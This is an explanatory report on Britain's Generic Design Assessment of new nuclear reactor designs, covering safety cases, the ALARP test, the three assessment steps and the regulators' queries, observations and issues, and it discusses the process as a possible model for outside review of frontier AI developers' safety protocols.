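# The UK's Generic Design Assessment of nuclear reactors as a model for reviewing frontier AI safety protocols

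## What is Generic Design Assessment, and why was it created?

Generic Design Assessment (GDA) is the process Britain's nuclear regulators use to examine a new reactor design before they license anyone to build it at a particular site. The company behind the design requests the review, pays the regulators' costs and writes the documents they assess. The review has up to three steps, each more detailed than the last, and the full process takes about four years. If the regulators are satisfied at the end, they issue a Design Acceptance Confirmation (DAC) for safety and security and a Statement of Design Acceptability (SoDA) for the environment. Together, these mean that a power station built to the design should be capable of meeting British standards.

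Developers of the most capable AI models also write documents about how they will keep their systems safe, and GDA is one worked-out method for outsiders to review a company's safety argument. Judging what could carry over to AI requires knowing what the nuclear regulators review and what kind of law they work under.

### The regulators

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is the independent regulator of safety and security at nuclear sites in Great Britain. According to ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024), it also regulates the transport of radioactive material and ensures that the UK meets its safeguards obligations, which are international commitments to keep civil nuclear material out of weapons. The Environment Agency regulates what a plant in England would discharge into air and water and what waste it would leave. Natural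 Resources Wales does the same in Wales, and joins a GDA when a company is likely to propose the design for a Welsh site.

The regulators call the company that submits the design the "requesting party". It is normally the reactor's vendor, but sometimes a consortium of the vendor and its partners.

Ministers control entry to Generic Design Assessment. A vendor of a small or advanced reactor applies first to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, whose officials look at its ownership, finances, technology and readiness. *New nuclear power plants*, the Environment Agency's guidance for vendors, explains that choosing which designs deserve assessment is a matter of national strategy, which the regulators regard as outside their responsibility. Once ministers request an assessment, the regulators alone decide whether to carry it out and whether to continue it. ONR will turn down a proposal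 if the design is so immature that its inspectors would risk becoming part of the vendor's design process.

### The safety case

In a GDA, the regulators examine a design and usually have no British plant to inspect, so they mainly study a safety case. This is a structured set of documents that sets out the claims, arguments and evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Here is a made-up and much simplified example for a reactor's cooling.

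- Claim: if the main cooling pumps stop, the fuel stays cool enough to remain intact.
- Argument: two backup systems start automatically, either one can cool the fuel alone, and they share no power supply.
- Evidence: temperature calculations for each fault, flow measurements from a test rig, and reliability records for the pumps and valves.

An inspector can challenge this case at any level. The evidence may be weak, because the temperature calculations come from a computer model that nobody has checked against an experiment. The argument may fail even though all the evidence is sound, because the two backup systems have separate power supplies but stand in the same room, where one fire would disable both. Or the claim may be too narrow, because it leaves out the used fuel in the storage pool. Laying the case out this way makes it easier to find which part is wrong.

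A real safety case is much larger. Before issuing a DAC, ONR typically expects to assess 22 technical topics, from chemistry and civil engineering to human factors and security. The vendor also writes an environment case, which must show that the design meets the environmental regulators' requirements and uses the best available techniques to prevent or minimise harm.

A developer can also make safety claims before it has all the evidence for them. Rolls-Royce SMR Limited is taking a small modular reactor (SMR) through GDA. The reactor's main parts would be made in factories as modules and assembled on site. At the end of the second step, ONR's *Generic Design Assessment of the Rolls-Royce SMR* reported no fundamental safety shortfall that could prevent construction, but made this "subject to the provision and assessment of suitable and sufficient supporting evidence". This is much narrower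 than a finding that the reactor is safe, because the safety argument was still unfinished.

### Goal-setting law and the ALARP test

The company writes the argument because British safety law is mostly goal-setting. Parliament sets the outcome, and the company must work out how to reach it and show the regulator that it has. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, on which much of the regime depends, obliges employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under prescriptive regulation, by contrast, the authorities write specific requirements and inspectors check whether a plant complies. A well-known American rule of this kind, adopted in the 1970s, requires the metal cladding around the fuel to stay below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 degrees Celsius) if a water-cooled reactor loses its coolant in an accident.

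Both approaches have drawbacks. A prescriptive rule is easy to check and tells a vendor in advance what will pass, but it works poorly for designs unlike those it was written for. A temperature limit for the cladding in a water-cooled reactor, for example, is of little use for a reactor cooled by liquid sodium. Goal-setting law copes better with new designs, but inspectors have to judge whether a design meets the goals. ONR publishes Safety Assessment Principles (SAPs) to guide them, which reduce the room for disagreement but do not eliminate it, so a vendor has to submit a case to find out whether its design will pass.

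The case must show that risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The company must keep reducing risk until the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it further would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. The gross disproportion test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment about a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed.

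ALARP can require a company to spend more on safety than ordinary cost-benefit analysis would. Let C be the cost of a safety measure and B the monetary value of the harm it would avert. An ordinary analyst recommends the measure if C is less than B. Under ALARP, the company must adopt it unless C is greater than k × B, where k is greater than 1. Suppose an extra valve costs £3 million and would avert expected harm worth £2 million. An ordinary analyst would not recommend it. Under ALARP, the company would have to argue that a ratio of 1.5 is grossly disproportionate, and it would probably lose.

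No statute sets the value of k, and regulators expect a larger margin where the risk is larger. In practice, inspectors usually check whether the design follows relevant good practice before doing any calculation. Relevant good practice means the standards that competent engineers already apply to similar plant, and if the design departs from them, the company has to justify the difference.

### Why the regulators created GDA

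The government's 2006 Energy Review reopened the option of building new nuclear stations in Britain, which had not started up a power reactor since Sizewell B in 1995. GDA was part of the response. ONR says the process grew out of earlier experience with new plants, when designs and safety cases had matured too late in projects. A standardised design, with a safety case well developed much earlier, would let the regulators finish their assessment sooner and leave a future operator with less uncertainty about the result.

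The engineering reason for reviewing a design before construction is that the designer can still fix a fault by changing the drawing. Once a manufacturer has forged the component or a contractor has poured the concrete, somebody has to pay to remove it or argue that it can stay.

The ALARP test makes this worse, although ONR does not put the point this way. The cost C in the test depends on when someone proposes the measure. A thicker wall or a second pump room may cost so little at the design stage that the company must include it. The same change to a half-built station can cost so much that it becomes grossly disproportionate, and the company may then lawfully leave it out. A late review is therefore more expensive and can also leave the plant less safe for the public.

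Standardisation was the other main part of the plan. A generic assessment covers the features of a reactor that would be the same at any site, so an operator can reuse the work at several sites. Regulators assess earthquake hazard, flood levels, cooling water and the competence of the eventual operator later, once there is a site and an operator to examine. The Environment Agency also accepts that some engineering details cannot be final during GDA, because they depend on suppliers or on the operator's own requirements. The regulators wanted designs that were mature enough for a meaningful judgement, but they did not need them to be complete.

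In 2007 the government asked the regulators to set up the new process, and they began with four designs. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited and GE-Hitachi withdrew theirs, the ACR-1000 and the ESBWR, part-way through. The UK EPR, from the French companies EDF and Areva, completed the process in 2012. The AP1000, from the American company Westinghouse, completed it in 2017 after a pause of several years.

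### What GDA does not replace

A company that wants to run a new reactor in Britain needs four other approvals, and a successful GDA supplies none of them.

- Regulatory justification is a decision that a type of reactor is worth having despite the radiation it involves. The Secretary of State for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs makes it under regulations of 2004.
- A nuclear site licence, from ONR, allows a particular company to install and operate a reactor at a particular site. ONR examines the company as well as the plant.
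- Environmental permits, from the Environment Agency or Natural Resources Wales, cover the construction and operation of the station, including its radioactive discharges.
- Planning consent takes the form of a development consent order from the Secretary of State for Energy Security and Net Zero, who decides whether the station may go on that piece of land.

Regulatory justification is the process most easily confused with GDA, because it also concerns a design rather than a particular site. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Rolls-Royce SMR gains justification*, the minister weighs benefits such as lower carbon emissions, energy security and jobs against the radiological risk to workers and the public. In GDA, regulators assess whether someone could build, run and eventually dismantle the reactor to the required standards, not whether Britain would be better off with it.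 The Nuclear Industry Association, a trade body, applied for justification of the Rolls-Royce reactor in July 2024. The minister granted it in 2026, but according to World Nuclear News' *Regulatory justification for Rolls‑Royce SMR* (2026), both Houses of Parliament still had to approve the legislation that would give it effect.

GDA is voluntary, and its result has no binding legal status. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Entry to Generic Design Assessment for Advanced Nuclear Technologies* (2022) warns that success in GDA does not guarantee success in any later application. The vendor still benefits, because the regulators take their GDA work into account when an operator applies for permits and licences, so the operator does not have to begin the argument again. The department and ONR expect most vendors to go through it.

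In practice, companies sometimes make commitments before the assessment is finished. Rolls-Royce SMR signed a contract in April 2026 to supply Britain's first small modular reactors, on Anglesey in north Wales, while the regulators were still in the detailed step of its GDA. The final investment decision is expected in 2029, which leaves time to act on the regulators' findings, but the company and its state-owned customer, Great British Energy – Nuclear, already have a lot to lose if the assessment goes badly.

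### The designs so far

The table shows the status, as of December 2026, of the two first-round designs that finished and every later entrant. Most dates come from *New nuclear power stations*, the Environment Agency's running list of assessments. Most of the designs are either pressurised water reactors (PWRs), in which water under high pressure carries heat from the fuel to separate steam generators, or boiling water reactors (BWRs), in which the water boils inside the reactor.

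| Design | Requesting party | Type | GDA began | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK EPR | EDF and Areva | PWR | 2007 | Accepted December 2012 |
| AP1000 | Westinghouse | PWR | 2007 | Accepted March 2017 |
| UK ABWR | Hitachi-GE | BWR | 2013; assessment from January 2014 | Accepted December 2017 |
| UK HPR1000 | China General Nuclear, EDF and General Nuclear International | PWR | January 2017 | Accepted early 2022 |
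| Rolls-Royce SMR | Rolls-Royce SMR Limited | PWR | April 2022 | In Step 3, the detailed assessment |
| Holtec SMR-300 | Holtec International | PWR | October 2023 | Ended March 2026 after Step 2, as planned; no DAC |
| BWRX-300 | GE Vernova Hitachi | BWR | January 2024 | Ended December 2025 after Step 2, as planned; no DAC |
| Natrium | TerraPower | Sodium-cooled fast reactor | June 2026 | In Step 1, the preparatory step |
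| Xe-100 | X-energy | High-temperature gas-cooled reactor | Ministers' request September 2026 | Admitted; start depends on agreed timescales and resources |

Holtec and GE Vernova Hitachi asked for only two steps, so the regulators carried out the fundamental assessment but not the detailed one. A headline saying that either company "completed" its GDA therefore does not mean that the regulators accepted its design.

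In 2024, ONR expected the whole assessment of the Rolls-Royce reactor to take 57 months and finish in December 2026. That date has slipped. The Environment Agency's *Regulating modular nuclear reactors* (2026) puts the launch of the public consultation, which must come before a decision, in February 2027.

The Xe-100 is at the very beginning of the assessment process. ONR made the start conditional on "the necessary arrangements around timescales and resources", according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment* (2026). Separately from any safety assessment, the government endorsed a plan on 3 December for up to 12 of these reactors at Hartlepool in north-east England, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Next generation nuclear project endorsed* (2026).

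Every design that has completed the assessment has been accepted. This alone is weak evidence of how demanding the process is, because a vendor that expects to fail can withdraw, and one that stays has years to fix what the regulators object to. Two of the first four vendors withdrew, though not necessarily because they expected to fail. The changes the regulators required are better evidence.

### Frontier AI safety protocols

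A frontier AI safety protocol is a document in which a developer of the most capable AI models states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it will apply. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are two examples. A developer might commit to testing whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and to tightening access controls if it could. Because the protocol sets out what the developer will do, it is closer to a plan for making a safety case than to a finished one. Still, an outsider judging whether the tests and safeguards are good enough is in much the same position as an ONR inspector assessing a new reactor design. The developer knows the system far better than the reviewer does and has money at stake in the verdict, and neither has much operating history to check the argument against. AI reviewers have even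 less history to use, because a developer may replace its best model within months, whereas the Rolls-Royce reactor is new but engineers have run pressurised water reactors for decades.

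## What must the vendor submit, and how is it reviewed stage by stage?

A vendor in GDA submits a generic safety case, a security report and an environment case, and the regulators work through them in up to three steps. ONR's August 2024 guidance sets out its expectations for safety and security. The regulators plan to replace that guidance by spring 2027, according to ONR's *Improving design assessment for new nuclear power stations*. Under ONR's *Guidance on assessment of new nuclear power stations*, the existing process stays valid for projects already in progress, including the Rolls-Royce SMR.

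### Three cases and three tests

The safety case is the largest submission. ONR wants it to be about as developed as a Pre-Construction Safety Report, the document an operator must produce before ONR lets it start safety-related construction at a site. It has to cover the plant's whole life, from construction to spent fuel storage and dismantling. The vendor can fill in the case during the GDA steps rather than finish it beforehand, because GDA is partly meant to influence a design that can still change.

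A fault schedule helps connect the parts of the safety case by listing what could go wrong, the protection against each fault and the equipment that provides it. A made-up entry might read: "Main cooling pumps stop, about once in ten years; backup cooling starts automatically; pumps A and B, valves C and D." An inspector who doubts that the fuel would stay cool can start from this entry and work down to the drawings and test records for valve C. ONR calls the link from claim to evidence the "golden thread" and regards it as vital. If nobody can trace the claim to the test records, the vendor has not shown that the valve is good, even if it is.

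Vendors may reuse documents they wrote for overseas regulators, but these are seldom enough on their own. An American application is meant to show that a design meets American rules. A British inspector also asks whether the vendor could reasonably have done more to reduce risk (the ALARP test). In its 2019 technical guidance, ONR accepts that vendors made many basic design choices without ALARP in mind, and does not ask them to repeat the work. But vendors must explain how they made the important choices and why the result is consistent with ALARP.

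The Generic Security Report covers theft and sabotage, to which ALARP does not apply. The government decides what threat a plant must withstand. ONR's reason is that the threat comes from an "intelligent adversary" whose planned actions do not lend themselves to numerical estimates of risk. Engineers can measure how often a pump fails, but a saboteur will choose whichever pump is least well guarded. Much of what frontier AI protocols cover is deliberate misuse, which is more like sabotage than equipment failure.

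In the environment case, the vendor must show that it has used the best available techniques. These include how people run and maintain the plant as well as the hardware. A technique is available only if the industry could use it on the necessary scale at a bearable cost. As with ALARP, the vendor has to compare its design with better alternatives and justify not adopting them.

The Rolls-Royce design shows how a feature that helps in the environmental review can raise questions in the safety review. Most pressurised water reactors have boron dissolved in the cooling water to help control the chain reaction. Neutrons turn some of the boron into tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that is very hard to separate from water. Rolls-Royce's engineers told the Environment Agency that their boron-free design would produce less tritium and discharge less water than similar reactors. That is an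 environmental advantage, but the control rods must then do work that boron does in other reactors, and ONR's inspectors have to be satisfied that they can. ONR warns vendors that blindly following good practice in one area can cause problems in another.

### Fixing what is under review

A generic assessment has no specific site, so the vendor has to describe an assumed one in a "generic site envelope", which sets out the earthquakes, extreme weather, surrounding population and other conditions that the design must cope with. ONR prefers an envelope that covers the range of possible sites for the plant.

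Suppose a vendor designs for ground acceleration of up to 0.3 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A site where the relevant earthquake would produce 0.25 g falls inside the envelope for that hazard. If the figure were 0.35 g, the site's operator would have to reopen that part of the case, even if the site met every other condition. A wider envelope suits more sites but raises the cost of every plant by adding protection that only the worst site needs. A vendor can instead use the characteristics of one real site, but ONR then has to check again whether its conclusions hold at any other site.

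The Rolls-Royce reactor building would stand on aseismic bearings, which absorb some of the ground's motion in an earthquake. World Nuclear News' *Prototype aseismic bearing completed for Rolls-Royce SMR* (2026) reports that the construction company Skanska has built a demonstrator of the pedestal for these bearings. Skanska said the trial proved its method of making the pedestal off site. The trial is useful evidence for a claim about manufacturing, but an inspector following the golden thread would need different evidence for a claim about how the building would move in an earthquake.

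The vendor must also freeze the design. It submits a Design Reference, which lists all the documents that define the plant, and fixes it at a date called the Design Reference Point. ONR agrees the first such date with the vendor during Step 2, and the safety case must match the frozen design exactly. Otherwise the engineers who calculate fuel temperatures might assume one type of pump after the designers have switched to another, and the safety case would describe the wrong plant even if neither team had made a mistake in its own work.

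Designs change during a four-year review, often because the regulators have found a problem, so the vendor runs a change control system. ONR expects this system to be much like the one a licensed operator uses to control modifications to a plant under construction. The vendor's staff sort each proposed change by its possible effect on safety and security, committees oversee the sorting, and the vendor alerts ONR to the more significant changes. ONR must agree before a significant late change can be included in the assessment. If ONR accepts the change, the vendor updates the design documents and agrees a new Design Reference Point.

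The vendor also keeps a second list, the Master Document Submission List, which records every submission, its latest version and any document the vendor has withdrawn. Each step has a cut-off date for new information. Before the assessment ends, the vendor consolidates everything, including its answers to inspectors' questions, into one consistent set. Any acceptance then refers to that set and to the frozen design, which makes it possible to tell later what the regulators accepted.

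The vendor must also record the assumptions that a future operator will have to honour, such as operating limits, maintenance schedules and emergency arrangements. A reliability calculation shows why. Take a standby valve that fails at random at a constant rate λ, where only a test reveals the failure. If the time between tests is T, the chance that the valve is broken when someone needs it is approximately

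λT / 2.

With a made-up rate of 0.02 failures a year and a test every three months, the valve's probability of failing on demand is 0.02 × 0.25 / 2 = 0.0025, or 1 in 400. If the operator tests the same valve once a year instead, the probability rises to 0.01, or 1 in 100. So a vendor that claims 1 in 400 has to pass the three-month interval on to the operator as a requirement.

ONR also examines the vendor's organisation. It expects qualified authors, checks on their work, a formal approval procedure and an independent review, with more rigour for subjects that matter more for safety. Inspectors assess these arrangements in Step 1, before most of the technical argument exists. That order makes sense because they will never read the whole safety case, and their confidence in the parts they don't read depends heavily on how the vendor produced them.

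### The three steps

The order of review roughly follows the structure of a safety case. Inspectors look first at the vendor's arrangements, then its claims and methods, and finally the evidence. The table lists ONR's indicative length for each step beside the dates for the Rolls-Royce SMR. Most of the dates come from the Environment Agency's *GDA Step 2 of the Rolls-Royce SMR fundamental assessment full report*.

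| Step | Indicative length | Main work | Rolls-Royce SMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initiation | 12 months | Agree scope and schedule; find gaps | April 2022 to March 2023 (12 months) |
| 2. Fundamental assessment | 12 months | Look for anything that would rule the design out | April 2023 to July 2024 (16 months) |
| 3. Detailed assessment | 24 months | Examine the evidence | Began August 2024; planned at 29 months |

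Before Step 1, the vendor signs an agreement to pay ONR's costs. Governments may also have to exchange assurances so that the vendor can lawfully export its design information. During Step 1, the vendor describes the reactor and the engineering codes used to design it, and agrees with the regulators what the assessment will cover. The vendor then carries out a gap analysis, comparing the documents it plans to submit with what British regulators expect, and writes a plan for closing each gap.

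The review requires frequent contact between the regulator and the vendor. In Step 1 of the Rolls-Royce assessment, ONR counted more than 200 engagements with the company and assessed more than 40 submissions. ONR concluded that the company had a clear view of how it would justify its design, but inspectors had not yet decided whether the justification would succeed.

The regulators now treat initiation as a separate activity, which a vendor can carry out while taking early advice from them. Step 1 does not count towards the regulators' new two-year target because, according to ONR, it contains no design assessment and its length depends partly on how well organised the vendor is.

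Step 2 is the first substantive technical review. Inspectors look for what ONR calls "showstoppers", problems so basic that they could prevent the design from being built in Britain. They concentrate on the methods and standards the vendor will use to build its case. For example, before reviewing a computer model's results for fuel temperatures in individual faults, an inspector would want to know whether the vendor has checked the model against experiments. At this stage the vendor only has to show that the design is *likely* to reduce risk to ALARP.

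Rolls-Royce SMR agreed to submit more than 500 documents during Step 2, according to World Nuclear News' *UK assessment of Rolls-Royce SMR design progresses*. At the end of the step, ONR found no fundamental safety shortfall. It also said, in a statement quoted in NS Energy's *UK SMR Competition*, that it had so far found no significant issue that might prevent a DAC. The Environment Agency reached matching conclusions about environmental permits and the SoDA in its *GDA Step 2 statement summary on the Rolls-Royce SMR*. These were the first Step 2 statements under the modernised process, according to World Nuclear News' *Rolls-Royce SMR progresses to final step of UK assessment*.

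In Step 3 the inspectors check whether the detailed engineering evidence supports the performance and reliability that the vendor has claimed, and "likely to reduce risk" is no longer enough. ONR expects the vendor to have submitted all the required evidence by the start of the step, so that inspectors can spend their time assessing it. The regulators are now tightening the entry requirements for Steps 2 and 3 because, in ONR's experience, assessment goes fastest when the design is stable and the documents are complete on the first day.

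Problems still emerge in Step 3. In September 2025, thirteen months into the step, ONR sent Rolls-Royce SMR a Regulatory Observation, its formal notice of a potential shortfall. ONR's *Cyber Security assessment submissions* (2025) gave the company seven weeks to agree a plan to resolve it.

Some evidence, such as tests on a particular pump, cannot be produced until an operator has chosen a supplier. In these cases, ONR assesses the vendor's arrangements for ensuring that the finished plant will match the claims.

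### When ONR can refuse

ONR can turn down a review if the assessment would not be "meaningful". For an assessment to be meaningful, the vendor must supply enough information on every relevant topic for inspectors to reach a judgement, and the inspectors must have examined a sample of it thoroughly. ONR applies this test from when it agrees the scope until the end of the review.

For a DAC, the relevant topics normally number 22, and they fall into a few broad groups:

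- The engineering of the plant: civil, mechanical and electrical engineering, control and instrumentation, structural integrity, chemistry, and fuel and core.
- What could go wrong: fault studies, probabilistic safety analysis, severe accidents, internal hazards such as fire or flooding within the plant, and external hazards such as earthquakes.
- People and management: human factors, radiological protection, conventional health and safety, conventional fire safety, and management for safety and quality assurance.
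- Waste and the end of the plant's life: radioactive waste, spent fuel and decommissioning.
- Security, and safeguards against the diversion of nuclear material.

A vendor can ask for less than a full assessment. For example, ONR would assess an early concept for a whole plant over two steps, provided the vendor covered all significant aspects of safety and security. It would also assess one reactor module from a plant with several, but would not issue a DAC until it had considered how the modules affect one another.

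ONR will not start an assessment if the design depends on cooling or power systems that the vendor has left out of scope, because it could not reach a reasoned view of the rest. It will also refuse to assess a novel control system by itself, because the same system might be adequate in one reactor and dangerous in another. A vendor therefore cannot have only its most impressive component reviewed and then advertise the result.

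The readiness review, held between steps, is a second control. ONR decides whether the vendor has properly completed the last step, can supply what the next one needs and has enough capable staff. ONR must also be ready itself. The vendor first assesses its own readiness, with some form of internal challenge, and sends ONR the results. The vendor must resolve any significant deficiencies found in the review before the assessment can move on.

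All the topics move to the next step together. Electrical engineering cannot enter Step 3 while fault studies is still in Step 2, because each relies on the other's results. If the fault analysts discover that the plant needs a third cooling pump, the electrical engineers have to find power for it. One late topic can therefore delay all the rest. If ONR agrees to postpone a step, it may also move its specialists to other work, which can add further delay.

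Funding can also delay progress. World Nuclear News reported at the time that Rolls-Royce SMR had to secure additional funding during Step 2 before it could enter Step 3.

### What the inspectors read

ONR assesses a sample of the safety case. Inspectors review the top-level claims and arguments broadly, then go into detail where a mistake would matter most. They also sample some less significant areas and areas where the vendor's control of the risk seems weakest. They use what they find to decide where to look next.

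ONR gives two reasons for sampling: it saves effort, and it can reveal a weakness that runs through the whole case. Simple probability shows what it is good at. Suppose a fraction p of the vendor's calculations contain a certain kind of error, and an inspector checks n of them at random and always recognises the error. The chance of missing it every time is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If one calculation in ten has the error and the inspector checks 30, the chance of missing it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If only one in a hundred has it, the chance is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. So a modest sample will probably catch a repeated error but can easily miss an isolated mistake. Inspectors therefore look most closely at the systems where a single mistake could be disastrous, rather than choosing at random.

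ONR tells the vendor which areas it intends to sample, so that the vendor can prepare those documents first. However, the vendor could polish those documents and neglect the others. ONR tells vendors not to treat the sample as the limit of what they need to do. It can also change the sample during the review, which makes neglect risky, although a vendor that correctly guessed what ONR would read could still benefit.

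When a sampled calculation contains an error, reviewers need to find out how it got past the vendor's own checkers, as well as having it corrected. If the checking procedure was at fault, every other document that went through it is in doubt.

### How the inspectors judge

The Safety Assessment Principles (SAPs) are the inspectors' main guide. In Step 2, inspectors work at roughly the same level of detail as the SAPs, and in Step 3 they use the more specific Technical Assessment Guides, which interpret the SAPs. ONR gives priority to an overall balance of safety. It does not treat the SAPs as a checklist or ask a vendor to compare its case with each one.

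The SAPs do contain numerical targets. ONR describes nine groups of them for radiation doses and accident risks, each with two levels. The Basic Safety Level (BSL) is the upper limit of tolerable risk, which a new plant should at least meet. The stricter Basic Safety Objective (BSO) is the level that ONR regards as broadly acceptable.

Target 9 is the easiest to work through. It concerns the total risk of accidents that would kill 100 or more people, whether at once or through later illness. In the 2014 edition of the SAPs, the BSL is 1 in 100,000 a year and the BSO is 1 in 10 million a year. (A revised edition was due in December 2026 and may change these figures.)

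Suppose a vendor finds three ways in which its reactor could cause such an accident, with frequencies of 10, 5 and 3 in 10 million a year. The total is 18 in 10 million, or about 1 in 560,000 a year. The BSL is 100 in 10 million, so the design meets it comfortably. But the total is 18 times the BSO, so the vendor has to consider whether it could reasonably do more to reduce the risk.

An additional backup system would cut the chance of the most likely of the three accidents from 10 in 10 million a year to 1 in 10 million a year. That reduction of 9 in 10 million a year adds up to 0.000054 over a 60-year life. If the accident would do £100 billion of harm, the backup is worth 0.000054 × £100 billion, or £5.4 million, ignoring any discount for harm in the distant future. If the inspectors expected a factor of 5 for gross disproportion at this level of risk, the limit would be 5 × £5.4 million,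 or £27 million, and the vendor would have to install a backup that cost £20 million.

The total would then be 9 in 10 million, still nine times the BSO. The vendor could stop there if it could show that any further measure would cost grossly more than its benefit was worth. ONR does not accept meeting a numerical target, even the BSO, as sufficient reason to stop looking for improvements. Apart from two dose limits in normal operation, the targets are not automatic pass-or-fail tests.

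Nobody can observe an accident rate of 1 in 560,000 a year, because all the world's power reactors have together run for only about 20,000 reactor-years. The vendor has to estimate it from the failure rates of pumps, valves, power supplies and people, and the total will be too low if the vendor misses a combination of failures. The target is therefore much more useful for finding the parts of a design that contribute most to the risk than for proving that the total is right.

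ONR also checks selected parts of the case itself, which it calls confirmatory analysis. For example, its staff or contractors might use a different computer program to calculate the fuel temperature in a fault the vendor has analysed. The vendor's answer is more credible if the two results agree. A disagreement means that at least one model is wrong or that the two teams started from different assumptions, so the inspector knows what to ask about. ONR may commission this work even where the vendor's analysis looks adequate.

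ONR charges the vendor for the contractors but makes the decision itself. It insists that its analysis does not replace the vendor's. If it did, a vendor could submit a weak case and leave ONR to repair it, and ONR would end up judging its own work. A vendor that disagrees with a decision can escalate it to the Chief Nuclear Inspector, and can then request a review of how ONR reached it.

### How the public takes part

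The vendor has to run a public comments process throughout its GDA. It publishes the safety, security and environment information on a website, leaving out commercially confidential or security-sensitive material. Anyone can send in a question or objection, and ONR expects the company to answer the relevant ones. The regulators take account of the comments and answers but remain responsible for the decision. Rolls-Royce's comments process continues through Step 3, according to Natural Resources Wales' *Rolls-Royce Small Modular Reactor design completes second step of regulatory assessment*.

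Public comment lets outsiders raise a problem while the company can still change the design. But they are commenting on an edited version of the case, and the company that wrote it also writes the replies. The regulators partly offset this by publishing their own assessment reports and formal notices of shortfalls.

The Environment Agency also holds its own consultation. Its *Ensuring nuclear reactor designs meet high standards of environmental protection* (2024) explains that the agency publishes its preliminary view of the design during the third step and invites responses. The public can then challenge the regulator's reasoning as well as the company's. For instance, an engineer might accept every figure for radioactive discharges but still argue that the agency was wrong to call the vendor's filters the best available.

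### The Rolls-Royce timetable

After Step 1, the company and regulators expected the process to take 53 months and finish in August 2026, World Nuclear News reported. By the end of Step 2, ONR's expected finish date had moved to December 2026. NucNet's *Small Modular Reactors* still gave the August date in a March 2026 report.

Neither date has held. If the Environment Agency opens its consultation in February 2027 as planned, Step 3 will be in its 31st month, compared with an indicative length of 24 months. The regulators will still have to consider the responses before they decide on a SoDA.

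The other two recent assessments give mixed evidence about the indicative times. The regulators completed Step 2 for the BWRX-300 in exactly 12 months, according to the Environment Agency's *GDA Step 2 of the GE Vernova Hitachi SMR fundamental assessment* (2025). The same step took 20 months for Holtec's reactor, according to the dates in the agency's *GDA Step 2 of the Holtec SMR-300 fundamental assessment* (2026). It took 16 months for Rolls-Royce's design, which no regulator had examined before. ONR regards a vendor's failure to supply good documents on time as the largest risk to completing any GDA, but that alone does not establish what delayed the Rolls-Royce assessment.

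## What happens when the regulators find a gap?

When inspectors find something missing or doubtful in a vendor's case, they send the vendor a written question. Each question has one of three grades, which determines how much work the vendor must do and whether the public can read the question. Most questions are minor. Over about four years, the regulators sent Hitachi-GE 1,519 routine questions about its boiling water reactor, the UK ABWR, and only two of the most serious kind.

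### Queries, Observations and Issues

ONR's guidance ties each grade to the size of the shortfall.

- A Regulatory Query asks for clarification or more information. It does not necessarily mean that anything is wrong.
- A Regulatory Observation tells the vendor that the regulators have found a potential shortfall and that resolving it will take new work.
- A Regulatory Issue also demands new work, but for a shortfall serious enough that it could prevent a DAC or a SoDA.

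In a made-up example about backup cooling pumps, an inspector who cannot find the test supporting a claimed flow rate would send a Query. If the vendor had never analysed what a fire would do to the pumps, the inspector would probably raise an Observation. If the vendor had no credible way to show that the fuel stays cool in any fault, that could justify an Issue.

A Query can become an Observation or an Issue if the vendor does not answer it satisfactorily. Inspectors can also raise a serious shortfall as an Issue without first raising a Query or an Observation.

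The vendor must answer an Observation or an Issue with a resolution plan. The plan sets out the work the vendor intends to do, how long it will take, and which parts of the safety case, security case or frozen design will need updating. It must be detailed enough to satisfy ONR that the vendor can deal with every relevant aspect in the time proposed. ONR treats the work and dates as indicative, because the vendor may later find a different way to reach an acceptable result.

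ONR usually sets the early deadlines and leaves the final one to the vendor. ONR's *UK ABWR Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (2014), an Observation sent on 20 August, gave Hitachi-GE until 11 September to acknowledge the letter and until 24 September to agree a plan, which would set the date for resolving the problem. The vendor has reason not to delay, because it pays the regulators' costs throughout and cannot get a full DAC until it has resolved every Observation and Issue.

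To close an Observation or Issue, inspectors judge the vendor's response against the expectations in the original letter, often after more Queries and meetings. If smaller matters remain, the inspectors pass them to a later part of the assessment or leave them to the future operator as Assessment Findings.

### What the public can read

The regulators publish every Observation and Issue, the vendor's resolution plan, and eventually confirmation that the vendor has resolved the matter. ONR does not commit to publishing Queries, although its assessment reports list and discuss some of them. ONR's *Summary report of the GDA* for the ABWR says that it published its Observations throughout the third step, so outsiders could read about potential faults while the review was under way.

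ONR removes commercial and security-related information before publication. The vendor marks what it wants to protect and must give its reasons. ONR warns against marking too much because this complicates handling and can cause delays. If someone requests a marked document under freedom of information law, the regulators still have to consider whether releasing it would be in the public interest.

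A reader can follow a serious problem from the regulators' letter to their reasons for closing it. Checking the engineering is harder, because the calculations that resolved the problem may be in the vendor's confidential documents.

### The first ABWR Issue: how radioactive is the plant?

ONR listed two Regulatory Issues for the UK ABWR. One concerned the reactor's "source terms", meaning the types, amounts, and physical and chemical forms of radioactive material in the plant that could expose people to radiation or leave as waste or discharges.

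Many other parts of the case depend on these numbers. Shielding is a simple example. Roughly 6 centimetres of concrete halves the gamma radiation from cobalt-60, a common contaminant in reactor pipework, so the dose behind a wall x centimetres thick is approximately

D × (1/2)^(x/6),

where D is the dose without the wall. If a pipe contains four times as much cobalt-60 as the designers assumed, the dose behind the wall is also four times what they calculated. They would need another 12 centimetres of concrete to bring it back down. The shielding engineers could have done their own work perfectly and still have built the wrong wall.

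Capability tests have a similar role in a frontier AI safety protocol, although ONR does not draw this comparison. If a developer bases its safeguards on tests that underestimate what a model can do, the safeguards may be too weak even if they work as designed.

Hitachi-GE's early submissions gave no figures for how much radioactivity to expect in the plant. According to ONR's *Assessment of the responses to RI-ABWR-0001* (2016), the source terms were then based on a report summarising industry experience up to 1973, which did not reflect the materials or water chemistry proposed for the UK ABWR. In April 2014, ONR and the Environment Agency jointly raised an Observation, asking Hitachi-GE in the first two actions to define the source terms and then justify them.

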